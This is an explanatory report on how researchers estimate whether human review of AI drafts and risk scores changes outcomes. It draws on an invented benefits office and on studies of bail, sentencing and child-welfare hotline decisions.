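# Measuring whether human review changes outcomes when AI writes the draft

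## What it means for human review to change an outcome

In human review of AI output, an AI system proposes a decision or writes a text, and a person approves, changes or rejects it before it takes effect. Organisations adopt it mostly in the hope that the person will catch the system's mistakes. Paperwork rarely shows whether review had this effect. For example, a signature on a letter shows that somebody approved it, but not what would have been sent without their review.

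In 2026, for example, Nevada was preparing to use a Google-run tool that drafts rulings in unemployment appeals from the hearing record and the relevant law. The referee, the state employee who held the hearing, must then sign the ruling. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the contract requires the tool to produce decisions that state workers judge correct 90% of the time, and a spokesperson said human review can add 10 to 30 minutes to a case. *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award submission by the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation, stresses that referees keep full authority over the decision and lists turnaround times up to 75% shorter. It doesn't report how many rulings referees change or whether the changed rulings are better. The contract's 90% requirement doesn't measure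 this either, because it applies to the rulings before referees review them.

### Scores and drafts

Researchers developed their methods for studying review largely on risk scores. A risk score is a single number that an AI system or a formula gives to a case, often with a cutoff that turns the number into a recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, analyses a trial of one example, the Public Safety Assessment, in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. The assessment uses nine factors drawn from an arrested person's criminal history and age to produce three scores, for the risks of missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula then combines the scores with local information and recommends either cash bail or release without a deposit. The judge chooses between the same two options, so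 anyone can see whether the decision matches the recommendation. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases.

In this report, a draft is the letter, memo or computer code that a large language model (a system trained on a large amount of text to produce text) writes, before a person reviews it. The final version is what the organisation sends, signs or merges after the review. A draft letter refusing a benefit contains a decision, along with a statement of the facts, a rule, a reason and probably a deadline for appeal. Any of these other parts can be wrong even when the decision is right, and a reviewer can fix one error and miss another.

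### Counterfactuals and quasi-experiments

To claim that review changed an outcome is to compare what happened to a case with its counterfactual: what would have happened to the same case under the arrangement that nobody used. Statisticians write this with potential outcomes. In the notation that Titiunik (2020), in *Natural Experiments*, sets out, each case has an outcome Y(1) with the treatment and an outcome Y(0) without it. Let the treatment be human review, and let Z be 1 if a person reviews the case and 0 if not. The outcome that anyone can observe is

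Y = Z × Y(1) + (1 − Z) × Y(0).

Each case is either reviewed or not, so researchers can never observe what happens to the same case both with and without review. Instead, they estimate the average effect of review by comparing a group of reviewed cases with a group of unreviewed ones. The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the groups are otherwise similar.

Random assignment is the cleanest way to get that resemblance. Under the definition Titiunik uses, the researcher in a randomized experiment controls and knows the assignment probabilities, and every case has a chance of treatment strictly between zero and one. An office where a caseworker signs every letter fails the last condition, because the chance of review is one.

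A quasi-experiment uses variation that the researcher did not assign, such as a cutoff or a rollout date, as if it were random. One of Titiunik's examples comes from Copenhagen, where officials in 1996 picked four of the city's fifteen districts to receive local administrations, and a researcher later compared voter turnout between those districts and the rest. A benefits agency would offer a similar comparison if new software reached its northern office in March and its southern one in June. The Copenhagen officials chose districts they thought were representative of the city, so the assignment was not random. Titiunik argues that such a study differs in kind from a randomized experiment because the researcher does not know how likely each unit was to get the treatment. *Conceptualising Natural and Quasi Experiments in Public Health* (2020) similarly argues that, outside rare cases such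 as lotteries, it is very hard to prove that assignment was as good as random.

### An invented benefits office

The following example is invented, because real offices seldom have all the numbers needed to show how these comparisons relate. At a benefits office, an AI drafts a letter granting or refusing each claim. A caseworker then reads the file and the draft, makes any changes and signs the letter. To keep the arithmetic simple, a letter counts as wrong only if it grants a claim the office should refuse or refuses one it should grant.

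Out of every 1,000 claims, caseworkers with no AI would get 100 wrong. With AI, 80 of the drafts are wrong. Reviewing caseworkers correct 30 of those 80, but they also change 10 of the 920 correct drafts to wrong decisions. That leaves 80 − 30 + 10 = 60 wrong letters sent.

The *assistance effect* is the difference in outcomes between people working with the AI and the same people working without it. In this office, the AI's help lowers the error rate by four percentage points, from 10% to 6%. The *review effect* is the difference in outcomes between drafts that a person reviews and the same drafts released unreviewed. Review lowers the error rate by two points, from 8% to 6%. An *override* is a final decision that differs from the AI's recommendation. The caseworkers made 40 overrides, a rate of 4%, and 30 of them were good and 10 were bad.

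A manager needs the assistance effect to decide whether to buy the software, and the review effect to decide whether to keep paying people to read the drafts. A two-point fall means the office carries out 50 reviews for each wrong letter it avoids. If a review took the 10 to 30 minutes that Nevada expects, that would be roughly 8 to 25 hours of staff time per error avoided. That may be money well spent when the error is a family's lost income, but the manager can't judge this from the four-point assistance effect.

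The two effects are related, since both end at the same 6%:

assistance effect = review effect + (error rate of drafts − error rate of unaided caseworkers).

If we write a reduction in errors as a negative number, this becomes −4 = −2 + (8 − 10). Converting one effect into the other therefore requires the error rates for letters with no AI and letters with no reviewer, and the office runs neither arrangement. Small changes to the invented numbers show how easily the three measures can diverge.

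| Per 1,000 claims | Unaided errors | Draft errors | Corrected | Spoiled | Errors sent | Assistance effect | Review effect | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The office as described | 100 | 80 | 30 | 10 | 60 | −4 points | −2 points | 4% |
| Careless changes | 100 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 | −2 points | 0 | 4% |
| Better drafts, no changes | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 | −4 points | 0 | 0% |
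| Stronger caseworkers | 50 | 80 | 30 | 10 | 60 | +1 point | −2 points | 4% |

If caseworkers make their changes carelessly, the override rate stays at 4% but review no longer has any benefit. If the drafts are better and caseworkers change nothing, the office reports the same four-point gain from AI, but none of it comes from review. And if caseworkers were already very good before AI, review would still take two points off the drafts' error rate, but AI drafting with review would do worse than having no AI.

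The review effect also depends on how accurate the drafts are. The caseworkers in the original example catch 37.5% of wrong drafts and spoil about 1.1% of right ones. If those rates stay the same while the AI improves, the caseworkers will spoil more letters than they fix once fewer than about 28 in 1,000 drafts are wrong. Real reviewers might well become more or less careful as the drafts improve, so an office can't assume that last year's review effect still holds.

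### The two effects in real studies

Researchers have measured assistance far more often than review. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from experiments comparing people using generative AI with people working alone. Only 171 of those results included a measurement of the AI alone, partly because the entry rules required a human-alone figure but not an AI-alone one. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people without it. In the 171 results, however, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. This second figure doesn't strictly measure the effect of review, because in some experiments the person alone did better than the AI alone. It also comes from 54 experiments that may differ from the rest. Even so, a reader who saw only the first figure would conclude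 that people and AI did best together.

The two effects have opposite signs in a study of skin doctors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer multiple-choice questions, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources and let them revise. Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, an assistance effect of almost 12 points. The published counts imply that the AI's own answers were right 644 times, or 87.5%. Broken down as in the benefits office example, the physicians ended up right on 31 of the AI's 92 wrong answers and wrong on 67 of its 644 right ones. Their final answers were therefore about five points less accurate than if they had accepted the AI's answer every time.

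That number can't safely be applied to office work, because the questions were exam-style and the physicians committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, which a caseworker who opens a finished draft does not do. The Wisconsin trial also had the opposite result. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the judge the recommendation did not measurably change the rate of wrong decisions, and that following the recommendation in every case would have done worse than the judge, mainly by imposing unnecessary cash bail.

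The nearest evidence for free text is again medical. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, asked 101 physicians to write management plans for real consultation cases and randomly varied their access to AI. Access improved the plans, but physicians with AI still scored below many AI systems working alone. They often left out good recommendations the AI had given them. Because they were consulting a chatbot rather than correcting a finished plan, the study is better evidence about assistance than about review.

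### What drafts make harder

For each signed letter in the benefits office, we can't observe what the same caseworker would have written from a blank page, or what would have happened if the draft had been sent unreviewed. Even if the office saved the draft, no claimant received it or had the chance to appeal against it. The comparison was easier for the Wisconsin researchers because the formula produces a recommendation for every case, including those where the judge never saw it, and judges choose from the same two options with or without the score. Two letters about one claim can differ in every sentence. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) limit their framework for randomized trials to a discrete decision or task with a single recommended action. They note that many generative models fall outside it, but they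 expect the same ideas about how people's behaviour shifts to apply. How an office works determines which results are missing when comparing the person alone, the person with the AI, and the AI alone.

In the invented office, 960 of the 1,000 letters keep the draft's decision, 910 rightly and 50 wrongly. Some of those caseworkers checked the file and agreed, while others just signed. Deference is the degree to which the final version follows the draft because of the draft's influence, rather than because the reviewer would have written the same thing anyway. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that a high share of outputs approved unchanged may reflect a strong model or a ceremonial review, and the share alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

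Reviewers may also defer to only part of a draft. A caseworker may recalculate the claimant's income but accept the legal rule without checking it, or reject the reasoning but keep the conclusion. Counting edited words will not reliably distinguish these cases. The material accompanying a recommendation also seems to affect whether reviewers defer to it. Chanda and colleagues examined cases in which the physician started with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the AI's citations supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the citations at random. But a drafted letter consists mostly of supporting material, so the pattern is worrying for anyone who has to review such letters.

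The last difficulty grows with time, because fewer and fewer people work without AI. Wu and colleagues put the share of American physicians who use large language models at 66%. Switching the tool off for a month does not restore the old baseline, because people who have worked with an AI may work differently without it. Wang and Baiocchi define the skilling effect as the difference between how people perform after losing the tool and how they would have performed if they had never had it. They also found that only 51 of 274 papers on randomized trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with behaviour that changes over repeated use. In the benefits office, the figure of 100 unaided errors comes from caseworkers who write their own letters every day. In a few years, some of the staff will never have written one, and the assistance effect will no longer have that baseline. The review effect does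 not depend on that group, since both sides of its comparison begin with a draft, but measuring it requires finding out what happens when a draft goes out unread.

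## How the effect of review is estimated when the AI gives a risk score

When an AI system gives a risk score and a recommendation, researchers know what it would have decided in every case, including those where a person chose differently. But they often don't know what would have happened if the AI's decision had been followed. If a judge detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out whether that person would have come back to court. The main study designs for handling this problem come from American courts and child-protection services, which keep records of the score, the decision and what happened next.

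Some of these designs estimate all or part of the assistance effect. Others compare people's decisions with those the algorithm would have made alone. This comparison estimates the value of human discretion, which is close to the review effect.

Suppose the benefits office had bought a scoring tool instead of a drafting tool. For each claim, the tool estimates the chance, from 0 to 100, that the office will overpay if it grants the claim. It recommends granting any claim that scores below 60. A caseworker sees the score and the recommendation, then grants or refuses the claim.

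### Cutoffs

If the AI recommends granting claims that score below 60, a claim at 59 gets the recommendation and a claim at 60 does not, although the two are almost equally risky. If caseworkers grant 85% of the claims at 59 and 70% of those at 60, the recommendation probably accounts for most of the gap. In a regression discontinuity design, the researcher fits one line to the cases below the cutoff and another to the cases above it, and estimates the recommendation's effect as the gap between the lines at the cutoff. The design assumes that nothing else relevant to the decision changes abruptly at the cutoff. This assumption would fail if, for example, the staff who calculate the scores lowered them from 60 to 59 for claimants they liked.

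Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, used such a cutoff to study sentencing in Virginia. From July 2002 the state scored people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who had no violent convictions and for whom the sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. The state's sentencing commission set the cutoff to identify the lowest-risk quarter, and for these defendants a ticked box on the cover sheet recommended a lighter alternative, such as probation. Defendants just above the cutoff, who had no such recommendation, were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than defendants just below it, and their sentences were about 23% longer. Age, race, gender and criminal record did not change abruptly at the cutoff, so officials probably weren't manipulating the scores. Judges still had plenty of discretion and followed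 the recommendation in only 44% of the cases that had one.

A jump at a cutoff could mean that judges became more lenient towards people below the line, harsher towards people above it, or both. Stevenson and Doleac had no scores from before the policy, so they predicted them from age, offence and criminal history. After the policy began, sentences fell by about 7% in the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10% in the fifth with the highest. It would therefore be a mistake to attribute the whole 23% to the recommendation making judges more lenient.

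Kentucky used risk scores before it attached recommendations to them, so a researcher could compare bail decisions made with and without a recommendation. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied about 131,000 bail decisions made in Kentucky between March 2011 and June 2013. Court staff scored each arrested person on a checklist worth up to 24 points, mostly about criminal history, and told a judge by phone whether the person was low risk (0 to 5 points), moderate risk (6 to 13) or high risk (14 or more). In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without asking for money. A judge who disagreed only had to give a reason, and "flight risk" was enough. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how staff calculated the score.

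Albright first used a difference-in-differences design, which takes the change over time in the group that a policy affects and subtracts the change in a group that it doesn't affect. The design assumes that without the policy both groups would have changed by the same amount. Compared with high-risk cases, the share of low- and moderate-risk cases with a lenient decision (no money required) rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31%, an increase of about 50%. The rate for high-risk cases hardly changed, so in Kentucky, unlike in Virginia, the change came from the group with the recommendation. Albright had less than twelve weeks of data from before the law, which is a short period for checking whether the two groups were already following the same trend.

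#### Separating the recommendation from the score

For cases near the 14-point line, Albright combined the two methods in what economists call a differences-in-discontinuities design. After the law, lenient decisions were 12.7 percentage points more common just below the line than just above it. But the label also changed at the line, from "high" above it to "moderate" below it, and fewer defendants below the line had a prior felony conviction (about 40%, against 60% above it). Both differences also existed before the law, when the gap in lenient decisions was 6.5 points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 points as the estimated effect of the recommendation. Since judges were lenient in 16% of cases just above the line, this is an increase of about 40%.

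There was one more complication. Before the law, staff and judges could skip the risk level during the call, but afterwards they had to discuss it. Some judges therefore got the score and the recommendation at the same time, and the 6.2 points could include some of the effect of the score. Let R be the effect of the recommendation, L the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high", F the effect of the difference in felony records, and ω the share of cases before the law in which the judge used the risk level. The two jumps are then

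after the law: R + L + F = 12.7

before the law: ωL + F = 6.5

and the difference between them is R + (1 − ω)L, which equals R only if ω is 1 or L is zero.

Albright estimated ω at the other boundary, between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. Lenient decisions jumped by 9.9 points at that boundary after the law and 7.9 points before it. If the jump was smaller before the law because some judges weren't using the levels, then ω is 7.9 ÷ 9.9, or about 0.8. That makes R equal to 6.2 − 0.2L. Nobody can observe L directly, but the equation for the earlier period limits it. If neither a worse label nor a worse record makes judges more lenient, L can be at most 6.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 8.1. R must then lie between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase in lenient decisions of roughly 30 to 40%.

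This calculation assumes that, before the law, judges used the risk levels equally often at both boundaries, and that judges who started using them after the law reacted in the same way as those who already did. It also depends on noisy estimates from the short period before the law. Albright therefore checked the result on people who faced only misdemeanour charges and scored zero on the checklist. A judge could see that they were low risk without hearing the label, so any change in their treatment should come from the recommendation alone. The share of lenient decisions in this group rose by about 15 percentage points, from a base of 66%.

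Most of these judges learned nothing new about the defendant from the recommendation, yet it changed their decisions. Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation takes less of the blame if the defendant commits a crime after release. If that is right, reviewers may agree with an AI more often even when they have learned nothing from it. The study measures only part of the assistance effect, because it compares judges who have a score and a recommendation with judges who mostly have just the score. It also measures decisions and not their consequences, so it does not show whether the additional lenient decisions were good ones.

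### Adoption dates

To estimate the whole assistance effect, researchers need to see people working without the AI, and the obvious place to look is the period before it arrived. A simple before-and-after comparison can mislead, though. Suppose that the benefits office got 11% of claims wrong in the year before it adopted its drafting tool and 6% in the year after, and that a neighbouring office without the tool went from 12% to 11%. The first office improved by 5 points, but it would probably have improved by 1 point anyway. Difference-in-differences gives

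(6 − 11) − (11 − 12) = −4 points,

which is the assistance effect from the original example. A staggered rollout, in which offices adopt the tool at different times, offers several comparisons of this kind until the rollout reaches everyone.

Virginia's courts adopted risk scores in July 2002, but only some defendants were eligible for scoring. Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible and ineligible defendants in the two years before adoption and the two years after. They left out the six court circuits that had already piloted an earlier version. The estimate would be biased if something else had changed at the same time for eligible defendants alone. The state keeps detailed records of its sentencing policies, and the only other change at that time made juvenile records easier to obtain in every type of case.

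Stevenson and Doleac found no net change in how often judges imprisoned nonviolent offenders, or for how long. The chance of a new felony conviction within three years rose by about one percentage point. The published version of their study (2024) describes the result as no detectable gain in public safety and no detectable fall in incarceration. The 23% gap in sentence length at the cutoff shows that judges paid attention to the recommendation, but sentence length changed by about zero overall when the same courts adopted the tool. The change at adoption measures what the courts got from having the tool, though it is the effect of the policy and not of the score itself, since about 30% of the defendants who appeared eligible never got a score.

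If an organisation introduces risk scores on a single date, a researcher can use that date as the cutoff. Travis County, Texas, had no research-based risk scores for defendants until 14 January 2013, when it began scoring more than three quarters of the people it booked into jail. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, compared people booked shortly before and shortly after that date. Release without a financial condition rose by 6.5%, and detention before trial fell by 8.5%. Violent crime by people awaiting trial did not increase, but there were some signs that nonviolent crime did.

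The design assumes that people arrested on the 12th are like people arrested on the 15th. This is easier to believe because the county had not announced the exact date, and because the date of booking, not of the judge's hearing, determined who got a score. In the 2018 working paper, Sloan and colleagues also checked for sudden changes at the switch. The number of bookings did not jump. Of 21 tests on characteristics such as age, criminal record and the seriousness of the charge, two showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about one expected by chance, and both differences were close to zero.

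Neither of the main effects lasted beyond two months. Comparing the days before and after a switch measures how people first react to a tool, which may not predict how they will use it a year later. The comparison also includes the effects of anything else that changed with the switch. In Travis County, that included an interview with court staff, who often added their own recommendation to release or detain.

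All these comparisons also assume that an AI output for one case doesn't change how the person handles another. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that this is often false. In one of their models, a judge starts following a score only once it has appeared in a large enough share of recent cases. If that share were 60%, an experiment that shows the score in half the cases, as the Dane County trial did, would find no effect, although showing it in every case would change many decisions. In their other models, judges lose trust after seeing the tool make mistakes, or respond less after too many high-risk warnings. Raji and Liu support this with theory and simulations, not measurements of real judges, so the size of the problem is unknown. The problem applies most directly where the same judge handles cases with and without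 a score, as Virginia's judges did.

### Which judge gets the case

Researchers can use cutoffs and adoption dates to measure what changes when people get an AI's advice, but not whether people improve on it. For that, they have to know how the algorithm's own decisions would have turned out, which isn't always possible. If a caseworker refuses a claim that the scoring tool recommended granting, the office pays nothing, so it can't discover an overpayment and never learns whether the tool was right. This is the selective labels problem, in which a decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. Leaving out the refused claims doesn't solve it, because caseworkers presumably refuse the claims that look worst to them.

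*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) presents a way to recover the missing outcomes, using 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges worked in rotating shifts, so people arrested at the same time and place were assigned a judge almost at random. Each judge saw a report with the algorithm's scores and its recommendation to release or detain. Judges overrode 18% of the recommendations overall, 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain. The outcome was misconduct before trial, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest.

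A judge might override the algorithm because she thinks it is wrong about who is risky. But she might also accept its ranking and simply want to release more people, or fewer. Releasing more people generally means accepting riskier ones, so a plain comparison of misconduct rates would make lenient judges look unskilled. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, the benchmark is the misconduct rate if the 80% with the lowest risk scores had gone free instead:

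effect of the judge's discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate.

A positive number means the judge's choices led to more misconduct than the score's ranking would have. Court records contain the judge's rate, but the algorithm's rate is harder to find because judges detained some of the people it would have released. The researchers estimated it in three steps.

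1. **Estimate what would happen if everyone below a given score went free.** Because assignment is close to random, each judge gets a similar mix of these low-scoring defendants. A judge who released all of them would reveal their true misconduct rate. Where no judge does, the researchers plot every judge's release rate for this group against the misconduct rate among those the judge released. They then fit a line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100%.
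2. **Repeat this for other scores.** Each cutoff on the score corresponds to a different release rate, so the results trace out a curve of how much misconduct the algorithm would produce at any release rate in the data. The researchers can then compare each judge with the point on the curve at the same release rate.
3. **Count the judges above and below the curve.** Some judges had few cases, and luck could put them on either side. The researchers adjust for this sampling error, which lets them estimate what share of judges did worse than the algorithm, although they can't reliably say so of each individual judge.

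The same calculation would work in the benefits office. Suppose that three caseworkers grant 80%, 90% and 95% of the claims scoring below 60, and that the office later finds overpayments in 10%, 11% and 11.5% of those grants. A line through these points rises by one percentage point for every ten-point increase in the share granted, so it reaches 12% when a caseworker grants every claim scoring below 60. That is the estimated overpayment rate if the office had followed the tool. Suppose also that 85% of all claims score below 60, and that a fourth caseworker grants 85% of all her claims, but not always the ones the tool would choose. If 14% of the claims she grants are overpaid, her discretion adds two percentage points to the overpayment rate. For every 1,000 claims, she makes 119 overpayments, compared with an estimated 102 if she had followed the tool.

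In the real data, judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points at their existing release rates, or about 15% of the average rate. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. About 69% did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release, though this figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points.

The result about random choice follows from two numbers. Among the people judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, while an estimated 14.7% would have done so if everybody had been released. If both figures are right, the people judges jailed were on average less likely to commit misconduct than the people they released. The second figure has a standard error of one percentage point, so the difference could be noise. The evidence for the comparison with the algorithm is stronger.

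A line extended beyond the data may be unreliable, but in this court the extension was short because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score. When Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge, and made the assumption most favourable to judges about everyone else, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. This estimate relies on near-random assignment. When the researchers ignored it and tried the best and worst possible outcomes for every detained person, the share of judges doing worse could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

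The method also requires an agreed definition of a good decision. The law in this city required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only new arrests, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its harm to society. The definition would be harder to defend elsewhere. Virginia's judges, for example, were often lenient towards young defendants, whom many people consider less to blame for their crimes. A calculation based only on reoffending would count that leniency as a mistake.

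This design comes closest to measuring the review effect, because it compares the algorithm plus a judge with the algorithm alone. It differs slightly in that the review effect compares the judge's decisions with the recommendations as issued, whereas Angelova and colleagues moved the algorithm's cutoff to match each judge. On average this matters little, since the algorithm recommended releasing about 84% of people and judges released 83%. The estimated misconduct rate for the people the algorithm recommended releasing was 13.8%, about two percentage points below the rate for those the judges released.

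Judges also differed widely in how well they did, which the averages don't show. Luck doesn't fully explain these differences, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for noise. How often a judge overrode the algorithm did not predict how well the judge did, so an organisation could not have identified its good reviewers by monitoring override rates.

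### Accidental errors in the score

Another way to study discretion, though rarely possible, is to look at what people do when the score is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, does this for the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, the workers saw a risk score from 1 to 20, based on government records about the family. If the model predicted a very high risk that a child would have to leave home, a flag appeared, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

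The county later discovered a glitch in which some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the screen sometimes showed a different score from the one the model should have given. The researchers had both scores and could compare calls that had the same correct score but differed in whether the screen showed it. Their regression covered 12,680 calls from before the tool and 10,946 from after it, and adjusted for the month, the worker who took the call and the type of allegation.

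Workers investigated more of the calls whose scores were too low, with odds of an investigation about 1.7 times as high as for similar calls with a correct score, according to the regression. If they had simply followed the screen, they would have investigated fewer. After investigating these families, the county was more likely to offer them services or reopen an old case, which suggests that the investigations were justified. When the glitch hid a flag that should have appeared, workers investigated about as often as when the flag was there. There was some sign that they followed flags that appeared by mistake, but only 41 calls had one.

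The glitch did not affect calls at random, which weakens these results. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the errors from other facts about the case. Calls with scores that were too low may have been more serious in ways that the model missed but the worker could hear on the phone, in which case workers would have investigated more of them anyway. The study is good evidence that workers did not follow the score blindly, but it does not show how many of the tool's errors they corrected. Selective labels are a problem here too, because the county learns whether a family needs services only if it investigates.

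Fogliato and colleagues rejected a cutoff design because the model's inputs come in steps, such as a count of earlier reports, so two families on either side of a threshold may differ in important ways. The checklists in Virginia and Kentucky have the same weakness, since they add up whole points. Stevenson and Doleac dealt with it by testing whether defendants' characteristics jumped at the cutoff. In Kentucky, the felony record did jump, and Albright needed the earlier data to remove its effect.

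The hotline study, in which human discretion looks much better, tested a different ability from the bail study. Hotline workers had the call itself and the full government records, and many had done the job before the tool existed. They were reviewing a score that had gone wrong because of missing data. The bail judges mostly decided from a short report, before speaking to the defendant, and were second-guessing a score that worked as intended. Fogliato and colleagues also did not estimate what would have happened to children if the county had followed the correct score every time, so their study gives no review effect to compare with the 2.4 points.

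### What each design needs

The benefits office's drafting tool lacks much of what these studies relied on. Its letter refuses a claim without a score showing how close the claim came to approval. Even if the developer could extract a measure of the AI's confidence, the letter's content might not depend on a fixed cutoff in that measure. The decision to grant or refuse is still binary, so a researcher can compare that part of the draft with the final version, but the rest of the letter doesn't fit into two categories. The method based on adoption dates carries over best, because it requires only that the office measure its errors the same way before and after the change. However, it estimates the assistance effect, not the effect of review.

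| | Cutoff | Adoption date | Near-random judge | Accidental score error | Does a drafting system supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the design estimates | Effect of a recommendation on decisions, a part of the assistance effect | Assistance effect | Value of human discretion, close to the review effect | Whether people follow or correct a wrong score | |
| One number to order cases by | Needed | Not needed | Needed | Needed | Usually not |
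| A discrete recommendation | Needed | Not needed | Not needed if there is a score | Not needed | For a letter that grants or refuses, yes; for a memo or code, often not |
| A binary decision | Helpful | Not needed | Needed | Helpful | For the decision in a letter, but not for the rest of the text |
| A group without AI | Not needed, but cases without the recommendation are | Needed | Not needed | Not needed | Only while some people still work without it |

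## Which comparison is missing when the AI writes a draft

A complete study of human review would compare the person alone, the person with the AI, and the AI alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues worked out how much researchers can learn about all three from a trial that runs only the first two. Their framework, published in its current form in 2025, assumes that the AI gives a yes-or-no recommendation. Another of its assumptions fails when the AI drafts a letter, and changing the framework to fix this makes most of the comparisons impossible.

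### The framework for a yes-or-no recommendation

In the Dane County bail trial, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) produced a recommendation for every arrested person, but whether the judge saw it was random. The framework describes each case with the symbols below. Some of these letters had different meanings in the earlier formula for review.

- A is the AI's recommendation: 1 for cash bail, 0 for release without a deposit. Researchers can compute it for every case.
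- Z is 1 if the judge sees the recommendation and 0 if not.
- D(1) and D(0) are the decisions the judge would make with and without seeing it, and D is the actual decision.
- Y(0) is what happens if the judge releases the person without a deposit: 1 if the person then commits a new crime, 0 if not.

A judge makes a false negative error by releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime, and a false positive error by imposing cash bail on someone who would not have committed one. The error rate is the share of cases with either error.

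The framework makes three assumptions.

1. Showing the recommendation can change the outcome only by changing the decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues call this single-blinding, because the arrested person doesn't know whether the judge saw the recommendation. The assumption would fail if the judge mentioned the recommendation and the person behaved differently as a result.
2. Among cases with the same recorded characteristics, whether the judge sees the recommendation has nothing to do with how the case would turn out. Random assignment guarantees this.
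3. Every kind of case has some chance of falling into either group. In Dane County that chance was one half.

The researchers also needed the usual assumption that one case doesn't affect another, and they analysed only first arrests to make it more believable.

Even with all these assumptions, nobody can calculate the judge's error rate in either group, because the selective labels problem makes it impossible to count the false positives. The researchers can still calculate how much the error rate changes when the judge sees the recommendation.

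Suppose the benefits office's tool only recommends granting or refusing a claim. The office shows caseworkers the recommendation for 1,000 randomly chosen claims and hides it for another 1,000.

| Per 1,000 claims | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granted, no overpayment | 660 | 690 | +30 |
| Granted, overpaid | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| Refused, rightly or wrongly | 300 | 280 | −20 |

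The office doesn't know how many of the refused claimants were eligible. But because chance formed the two groups, each should contain about the same number of eligible people. If 30 more of them received a grant, then 30 fewer received a wrongful refusal. Together with the 10 avoided overpayments, that makes 40 fewer errors, or a fall of four percentage points. In the framework's symbols, where Y is the observed outcome and D = 0 means a grant,

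change in error rate = [P(Y=1, D=0 | Z=1) − P(Y=1, D=0 | Z=0)] − [P(Y=0, D=0 | Z=1) − P(Y=0, D=0 | Z=0)]

= (3% − 4%) − (69% − 66%) = −4 points.

If 720 of every 1,000 claimants are eligible, the error rates are 10% and 6%, as in the original example. If 800 are eligible, they are 18% and 14%. The difference is four points either way. (Anyone checking the derivation should know that the published article prints one intermediate line with the wrong sign, although its theorem is correct.)

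### The AI alone

A judge made every decision in the Dane County trial, so the comparison with the AI alone has to come from the cases where the judge's decision differed from the AI's recommendation. Ben-Michael and colleagues give the counts for all 1,891 cases in a 2024 version of the paper.

| | PSA recommends release | PSA recommends cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without the recommendation: release | 510 (54.1%) | 195 (20.7%) |
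| Judge without the recommendation: cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 149 (15.8%) |
| Judge with the recommendation: release | 543 (57.3%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Judge with the recommendation: cash bail | 70 (7.4%) | 173 (18.2%) |

The judge did not see the recommendation in 943 cases. In 659 of them the judge and the PSA chose the same thing, so both were right or both were wrong. In 195 the judge released someone for whom the PSA recommended bail, and the records show whether that person committed a new crime. In the other 89 the judge set bail against the PSA's recommendation, so the records can't show whether the person would have committed a new crime if released. If none of the 89 would have, the judge made 89 mistakes that the PSA would have avoided. If all of them would have, the PSA would have made 89 mistakes that the judge avoided. The difference between the two error rates could therefore lie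 anywhere in a range almost 19 percentage points wide.

Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow this range using the other half of the trial, where the judge released more of the people the PSA would have released, so more of their outcomes are known. The range is narrower when the judge and the AI agree more often.

We can draw some conclusions even from a wide range. Even if the judge was wrong to demand bail from all 89, the PSA would have produced more false positives than the judge as long as more than 89 of the 195 people released against its advice committed no new crime. This is very likely, because only about a quarter of people in the trial committed one. It also fits the excess of unnecessary bail that the researchers found under the PSA alone.

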